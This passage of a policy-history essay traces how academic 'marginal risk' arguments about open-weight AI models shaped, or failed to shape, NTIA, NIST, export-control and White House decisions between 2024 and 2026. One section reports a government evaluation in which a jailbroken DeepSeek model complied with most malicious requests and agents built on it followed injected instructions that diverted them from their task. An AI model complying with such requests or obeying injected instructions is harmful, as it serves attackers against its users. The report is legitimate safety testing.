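One test of the researchers' importance is whether agencies that did not use their argument reached a similar view. The closest example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its chair, Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, told start-up founders on 25 July that open weights could lower their costs and protect them from sudden price rises by closed developers.

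Khan also saw problems. A company might release open models to attract developers and then close them once it dominated the market, or impose licence terms that kept others from competing. Criminals were already using AI to clone voices and make sexual images of people without their consent. Khan still supported open weights, without asking whether open models added to these harms. According to Jung, in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC’s August Open Commission Meeting*, the FTC's technology staff published a blog post that summer listing similar benefits, including lower costs and more consumer choice.

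The FTC's example shows that federal officials could support open weights on competition grounds alone. But the president had not asked the FTC whether to restrict weights, and the agency had no duty to weigh the danger of biological weapons. Khan also spoke in the same week that NTIA sent its report to the White House, too late for the speech itself to have made much difference.

CISA is a better comparison because security is its job. Cable and Black saw "significant value" in open models for cybersecurity, competition and innovation. They based their argument on the history of hacking tools that anyone can download. Security experts had debated those tools for decades and mostly concluded that publishing them helped defenders more than attackers, who often got them anyway.

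Cable and Black did not cite the researchers in their blog post. They did call the models "open foundation models" and define them by their widely available weights, as the researchers had, so CISA may have known of their work. But CISA's case for openness rested mainly on its experience with software.

These views could reach NTIA's report directly. Hall explained in March that other agencies review such reports and would probably have agreed to anything NTIA published. The researchers therefore had to influence more than NTIA's staff to change the outcome, and officials elsewhere had their own reasons to accept or reject a restriction.

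### Agreement among outside experts

Experts outside government were also moving towards NTIA's position. In late April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, brought together people from AI companies, universities and non-profits for several days of discussion in Italy. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reported seven points of emerging agreement. One was that developers should base release decisions on marginal risks and marginal benefits. Another was that there was no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model it clearly should have kept closed.

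The 18 authors included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Elizabeth Seger, who had led one of the more cautious reports on open release. They thought some future models could justify tighter limits. NTIA could have reached much the same position by listening to almost any mixed group of experts that spring.

But the Carnegie group was not independent of the researchers. Its participants included Peter Henderson, who had co-written the February paper and signed the joint comment; Aviya Skowron of the research group EleutherAI, who had also co-written the paper; and Deborah Raji, who had also signed the comment. Bateman and colleagues did not cite a source for their point about marginal risk, and they left open which baseline an analyst should use. Their paper came out on 23 July, too late to shape the report, though the participants could have shared their views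 with officials earlier.

In July, Davidson told the Associated Press that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk", and that NTIA's report reflected "a more balanced view". The researchers had worked to bring about that change, but so had Meta, Mozilla and many others, and Davidson did not say what had caused it.

### Could the Commerce Department have restricted weights?

Hall told the CSIS audience that NTIA was "not a regulator" and that the president and other agencies would decide whether to act on its advice. When NTIA recommended compulsory audits of some closed models, it added the condition "where authority exists".

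The wider department could control some exports, but nobody had established how far that power extended to weights, and the First Amendment might limit it. Bateman and colleagues wrote that divided authority had forced federal officials to rely on "ill-fitting powers" such as the Defense Production Act. Biden had used that Cold War law to make developers of the largest models report to the government. Requiring developers to report a model's test results is much less intrusive than forbidding them to publish the model.

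A broad restriction would therefore have needed either an act of Congress, which rarely passes major laws on technology, or a use of export law that someone would probably have challenged in court. These obstacles made "not now" an attractive answer whatever the researchers wrote, but NTIA had another option. The president had asked for recommendations, so it could have advised him to seek new powers from Congress, much as Blumenthal and Hawley wanted.

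Even without the researchers, NTIA would probably have advised against immediate restrictions. But its report would probably have defined marginal risk more loosely and had a weaker passage on NCII.

### Meetings and former officials

The researchers and their co-authors also had chances to speak directly to officials. One researcher appeared at the event where Davidson gave his December speech. Their Stanford centre, CRFM, was represented at a meeting with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo before the comment deadline. The Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models* (2024) lists the marginal benefits and risks of open models first among the topics discussed.

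Raimondo moderated the discussion, so a cabinet member was discussing the researchers' central idea with someone from their centre. But CRFM was one of 12 organisations there, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and RAND, and the department did not say who chose the topics or what anyone argued. Davidson may also have already adopted the term by then.

The clearest personal exchange took place at the CSIS event in March. Skowron, who sat on the panel with Hall, warned against "bundling all the risks together", because each has a different baseline and different remedies. Near the end, Hall said he wanted proposals tied to specific risks, "per Aviya's comment". This was one of the few times an official publicly credited a point to one of the paper's authors. NTIA later recommended a separate indicator and threshold for each risk. But Skowron was speaking for EleutherAI, and the risk-by-risk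 approach is not unique to the paper.

NTIA also heard from advocates of open-source software. According to the Open Source Initiative's *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI*, the agency's staff wanted to learn from that community's past dealings with the government. The Initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, spoke at the meeting. He had co-written the February paper, but he represented an organisation that had promoted openness long before anyone talked about foundation models.

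Two signatories of the joint comment, Alondra Nelson and Rohini Kosoglu, had held senior posts in the Biden administration but left them before Biden signed the order in October 2023. They knew how the White House worked and probably still knew people there, which may have helped the comment get a careful reading. But Davidson mentioned neither of them in his speeches and interviews about open weights, and their former jobs are not evidence that they lobbied anyone.

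The researchers made modest claims at the time. In their February 2024 blog post, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that NTIA had cited their brief in its request for comment, and said they expected the responses to inform its report. NTIA wrote that it had based its findings "in large part" on the 332 comments, two public events and its other consultations. Davidson likewise credited the comments and listening sessions as a whole, and neither he nor Raimondo named any outside group in the NTIA (2024) press release announcing the report.

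## Which other federal decisions show their influence?

Among federal documents, the researchers' influence is clearest in a set of voluntary guidelines on AI misuse, to which officials added a list of items that Stanford researchers had proposed. Other federal decisions between 2024 and 2026 mostly left developers free to publish weights, but officials had reasons for this that did not depend on the researchers' work. After President Trump took office in January 2025, those reasons included competition with China.

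### The accountability report of March 2024

NTIA published its report on AI accountability on 27 March 2024, the date on the joint comment, so the comment can't have influenced it. The researchers' June 2023 filing could have, since NTIA had asked for comments on accountability for the report. In it, the agency made no decision on open weights, which the president had already assigned to a separate report.

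NTIA recommended that developers disclose more about their systems, for instance in standard labels like those on food. It also recommended that federal agencies require independent audits of high-risk systems where needed. The Stanford and Princeton researchers had asked for public evaluations and for outside researchers to have access to models. But NTIA chose audits as the subject of its inquiry before anyone commented, and it received more than 1,400 comments, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

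The accountability report also helps to explain why NTIA went further on disclosure in its July 2024 report on open weights than the joint comment had proposed. The agency had already favoured compulsory audits and disclosure in some cases before it could have read the comment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* described "appropriate transparency" as a watchword of both reports. Both reports made only non-binding recommendations.

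### A list that officials copied

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, develops technical standards. In July 2024 its AI Safety Institute released a first draft of guidelines on how developers can keep people from misusing their most capable models. The draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), advises developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and to monitor and report misuse after releasing it.

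The first draft already contained the idea of marginal risk, though not the term. NIST advised developers to estimate how much a model would help a wrongdoer compared with other models and digital tools. It cited the February 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues for this, along with RAND's study of biological weapons.

Both university centres sent NIST comments on 9 September 2024. The Stanford centre supported the draft overall and mostly asked for better testing, in a comment that Bommasani signed (Stanford HAI, 2024). In the Princeton comment, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues asked developers to consider AI agents that can carry out attacks and to base release decisions on marginal risk (Princeton CITP, 2024).

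NIST released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025. In the first draft, it had asked developers to describe each test "in enough detail to reproduce it". The Stanford researchers had called this too vague and suggested naming data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (the settings for running the model) and evaluator models (which grade the answers). In the second draft, NIST kept the original sentence and listed all five items after it, in the same order.

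NIST's staff are very unlikely to have arrived at this list independently. The change is better evidence of influence than any citation in NTIA's July report. But the list concerns how to make tests repeatable, which matters as much for closed models as for open ones.

NIST's response to the researchers' other requests was mixed:

| Request in September 2024 | Who asked | What NIST did in the second draft |
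|---|---|---|
| List what others need in order to repeat a test | Stanford | Added the five suggested items |
| Report publicly how far training data overlap with test data | Stanford | Still asked developers only to avoid and measure the overlap |
| Set out protections for outside researchers in detail, including a way to appeal | Stanford | Kept its general advice almost unchanged |
| Write guidance for others in the AI supply chain | Stanford | Added a section on the roles of eight groups, including model-hosting sites |
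| Affirm that the guidelines should not deter open release without evidence of marginal risk | Stanford | Limited the guidelines to marginal risk, but did not include this statement in their scope |
| Consider AI agents that could carry out attacks | Princeton | Discussed tests of agents in a new appendix on cyberattacks |
| Work with the people who defend likely targets | Princeton | Added this to its examples of ways to reduce risk |
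| Base release decisions on marginal risk | Princeton | Used the term in the scope and the advice on assessing risk, but not in the advice on release |

The Stanford researchers also asked NIST to endorse adverse event reporting, which Daniel Ho had recommended at the 2023 workshop. NIST made few changes to its advice on sharing reports of misuse.

### How marginal risk reached the guidelines

In the second draft, NIST wrote that the guidelines apply to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces" and called this the marginal risk. It cited NTIA's July report and the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. It also cited the paper in three other endnotes, including one on how hard it is to withdraw a model once its weights are public. NIST added a citation to Narayanan and Kapoor's post *AI safety is not a model property*, which both September comments had cited.

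NIST's advice on assessing risk covers most of the six steps in the researchers' framework. NIST says developers should identify who might misuse the model and how, compare it with existing tools, consider existing barriers and how well society could defend itself, and state what remains uncertain. In this general advice, NIST does not separately ask how much of the harm already occurs without the model, a question close to the researchers' second step.

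The term "marginal risk" could have reached NIST by several routes. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, commented on the first draft and pointed NIST to the marginal-risk framework in NTIA's report (SIIA, 2024). NTIA had cited the researchers when it defined marginal risk, so their work may have influenced NIST indirectly as well as directly.

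Other changes probably came from elsewhere. In the first draft, NIST told developers to decide what level of risk they would consider unacceptable for each threat, but it dropped that practice from the second draft, although neither university comment had asked it to. It also stopped listing cancelling a release as an option when a developer could not manage the risk. The AI Alliance, the industry coalition that had opposed California's SB 1047, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations too.

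The Princeton comment suggests that the government may also have influenced the researchers. In their February paper, Kapoor and colleagues described the existing risk as the harm that occurs without open models. By September, Princeton CITP defined marginal risk as the risk added to that of "already-released models as well as existing technology". NTIA had made the same comparison with released models six weeks earlier, in the third condition of its test. The researchers may instead have changed the definition because NIST was advising developers on single releases.

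The new baseline made their method easier to apply but weakened its protection against small increases in risk adding up. The Princeton researchers asked developers to update their assessments as more capable models came out, but updating does not solve this problem if it raises the baseline.

The guidelines were voluntary, and the second draft was open for comment until 15 March 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days after the draft's release, but NIST had also based the work on the National AI Initiative Act, which the revocation did not affect. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), in a later update, describes the guidelines as an active initiative as of August 2025.

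### An export control that left out open models

The Commerce Department published an export rule on advanced chips and model weights on 15 January 2025, the same day NIST released its second draft. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the first export control classification for model weights. The Federal Register text limits the control to the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

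According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the framework would generally have required a company to get a licence before sending a closed model's weights to any other country if it had trained the model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The framework did not control weights that anyone could freely download. The Commerce Department said it left these out because the economic and social benefits of publishing weights currently outweighed the risks.

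Oddly, this meant a developer would have needed a licence to put a powerful model's weights in a foreign data centre, where it could still guard them, but not to publish them openly. Few companies would give away a model worth billions of dollars to avoid applying for a licence. But the rule would not have stopped a company that already planned to publish, however dangerous the model.

The outcome matched NTIA's advice against restricting open weights for the time being, and the department's reasoning resembled NTIA's weighing of benefits against risks. But existing export rules gave officials a simpler reason not to restrict open weights, because they already excluded most technology published without restrictions on its further distribution. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the new rule relied on that definition of "published". Restricting open weights would have required an exception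 to a long-standing principle and raised the constitutional problems that some commenters had described to NTIA.

The rule did apply a form of marginal-risk reasoning to closed models. It excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling their export would achieve little if a foreign company could download something better. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* advised companies that they could make this comparison themselves, using official guidance, or ask the department to do it. The reasoning is close to NTIA's third condition, which concerns what a model adds to those already public, although here officials applied it to closed models.

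The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, that it would rescind it, and told officials not to enforce it. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The decision ended a planned restriction on closed weights but changed little for open weights, which the rule did not restrict.

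Export controls could still affect open models indirectly, for example by making it harder for foreign developers to get chips for training. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (*Lawfare*, 2026), Khawam argues that such controls can work only at the right "chokepoints", because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The Stanford and Princeton researchers had also used the idea of choke points, but to find places to stop misuse after a model's release.

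### The Action Plan's reasons for supporting open models

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 cancelled Biden's request for advice on open weights, but NTIA had already delivered its report. The revocation also removed the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model as a basis for new federal work. It neither restricted nor protected open weights. Three days later, Trump signed an order calling for a plan to maintain US dominance in AI.

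In *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told federal agencies to create a "supportive environment" for open models and left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights. This was a firmer endorsement than NTIA's, which combined support for open models with a plan to restrict them if the risks grew.

Three of the plan's reasons closely resemble benefits that Kapoor and colleagues described in 2024. Start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data on their own systems, and academics can run experiments that require access to the weights. But Meta, Mozilla, the FTC and many others had also made some or all of these points, and the plan credited no outside researchers for them.

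The plan's other main reason was American power abroad. The White House wanted leading open models "founded on American values" and expected some to become global standards in business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value". The obvious competitor was China, where DeepSeek had released a powerful open model in January 2025. Its success made choosing between open and closed models look partly like choosing between American and Chinese ones.

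The Action Plan cited competition with China as a reason to publish American models. The researchers had paid little attention to this argument, and Caleb Withers had earlier cited the same competition as a reason for caution about publishing the best ones.

The plan's case for open models did not use the concept of marginal risk. Officials started from the benefits of open models and the danger of falling behind. They did not ask whether the evidence justified a restriction, so they did not need the concept. The researchers' work may have made open models more respectable in Washington, but nothing in the plan's text indicates that their work changed it. Vice President JD Vance had supported open-source AI before taking office, and other senior officials had commercial and strategic reasons to support it.

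The plan did include one measure similar to those the researchers had favoured. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. But Biden's executive order had already promoted screening, so the measure is also weak evidence that the researchers influenced the plan.

Congress acted separately on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), one of the two harms for which the researchers had found the most evidence. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images of real people, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The researchers had recommended acting against distribution, but so had victims' groups and several legislatures. The law does not regulate the models themselves, even versions tailored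 to make sexual images, which Kapoor and colleagues thought governments could justifiably target.

### What became of NTIA's monitoring plan

NTIA called for active federal monitoring of open weights, with indicators and thresholds for each risk. The government carried out parts of this, but mainly through programmes with other aims.

The AI Safety Institute tested some closed models before their release. NIST's second draft cites the institute's evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, from November and December 2024. The testing fitted NTIA's idea of using closed models as an early warning of what open ones could soon do. But the institute had general reasons to test leading models, so the evaluations do not show that it was following NTIA's plan.

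In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to study foreign AI systems as well. The Action Plan called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. It also called for NTIA, which had earlier proposed monitoring open weights, to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

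CAISI published an evaluation on 30 September 2025 that compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 tests. The American models included GPT-5, which is closed, and gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had released that August. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models performed worse overall, especially on software engineering and cybersecurity tasks.

It also found them easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick to get past the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. In another test, agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their task.

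These comparisons are useful to a company choosing a model for its customers or employees, but less useful for judging the marginal risk of publishing weights. Someone determined to misuse an open model can fine-tune away its safeguards, so the difference between 94% and 8% might shrink or disappear. The researchers' framework would also have required a comparison with existing tools.

CAISI's evaluation provided some evidence of how far open models lag behind leading closed ones, which NTIA had recommended measuring. But CAISI did not connect its results to a plan for action, and its published evaluation included no threshold for restricting open weights.

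### An exemption for American open models

The federal government expanded its AI testing in 2026 but treated open models differently. In June, Trump signed an executive order giving the government access to certain models up to 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August, the White House described the testing framework to leading AI companies. Under it, developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but American open-weight models would be exempt.

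Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check it for marginal-risk reasoning or citations, as they can with the NTIA and NIST reports.

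The exemption reverses the unequal burden that the researchers warned of in their December 2023 brief, because it puts the work of testing only on closed developers. But the researchers had not asked for open models to be exempt from testing, and in June 2023 some of them had wanted to make testing compulsory.

The framework makes some sense if the best open models stay well behind the best closed ones, because tests of closed models would then give the early warning NTIA had wanted. It makes less sense if an American company releases an open model as capable as the closed ones.

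Later review may guard against this. Xinhua reported that models exempt at first might have to undergo review if they became much more capable. This resembles NTIA's plan to act once a risk grows, but it would work only if officials noticed the improvement before the developer published the weights. Chinese open models are a separate problem because the framework covers American developers, and CAISI may be unable to test a Chinese model before its public release.

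Open weights did not become a priority in every federal strategy. Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that an August 2026 White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security leaves them out. The omission does not restrict open models or cancel the Action Plan's support for them. At the time, the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

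On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The Alliance emphasised benefits across many industries, including lower costs. The researchers had made the same kind of economic argument in 2024, but companies had their own reasons to make it.

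### The researchers' position in late 2026

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three of the researchers at the centre of the 2023 and 2024 work, published a broader statement on AI policy called *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remake society and with people who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

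They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The essay covers a wider range of futures than the 2024 framework, which dealt only with deliberate misuse.

To reduce risk, the researchers mainly recommend institutional reform and a more resilient society, which they describe as the most neglected defence against the dangers of AI. The framework's fifth step and the brief's advice on choke points also dealt with society's defences. Such defences would also work against the Chinese open models that US pre-release testing does not reach.
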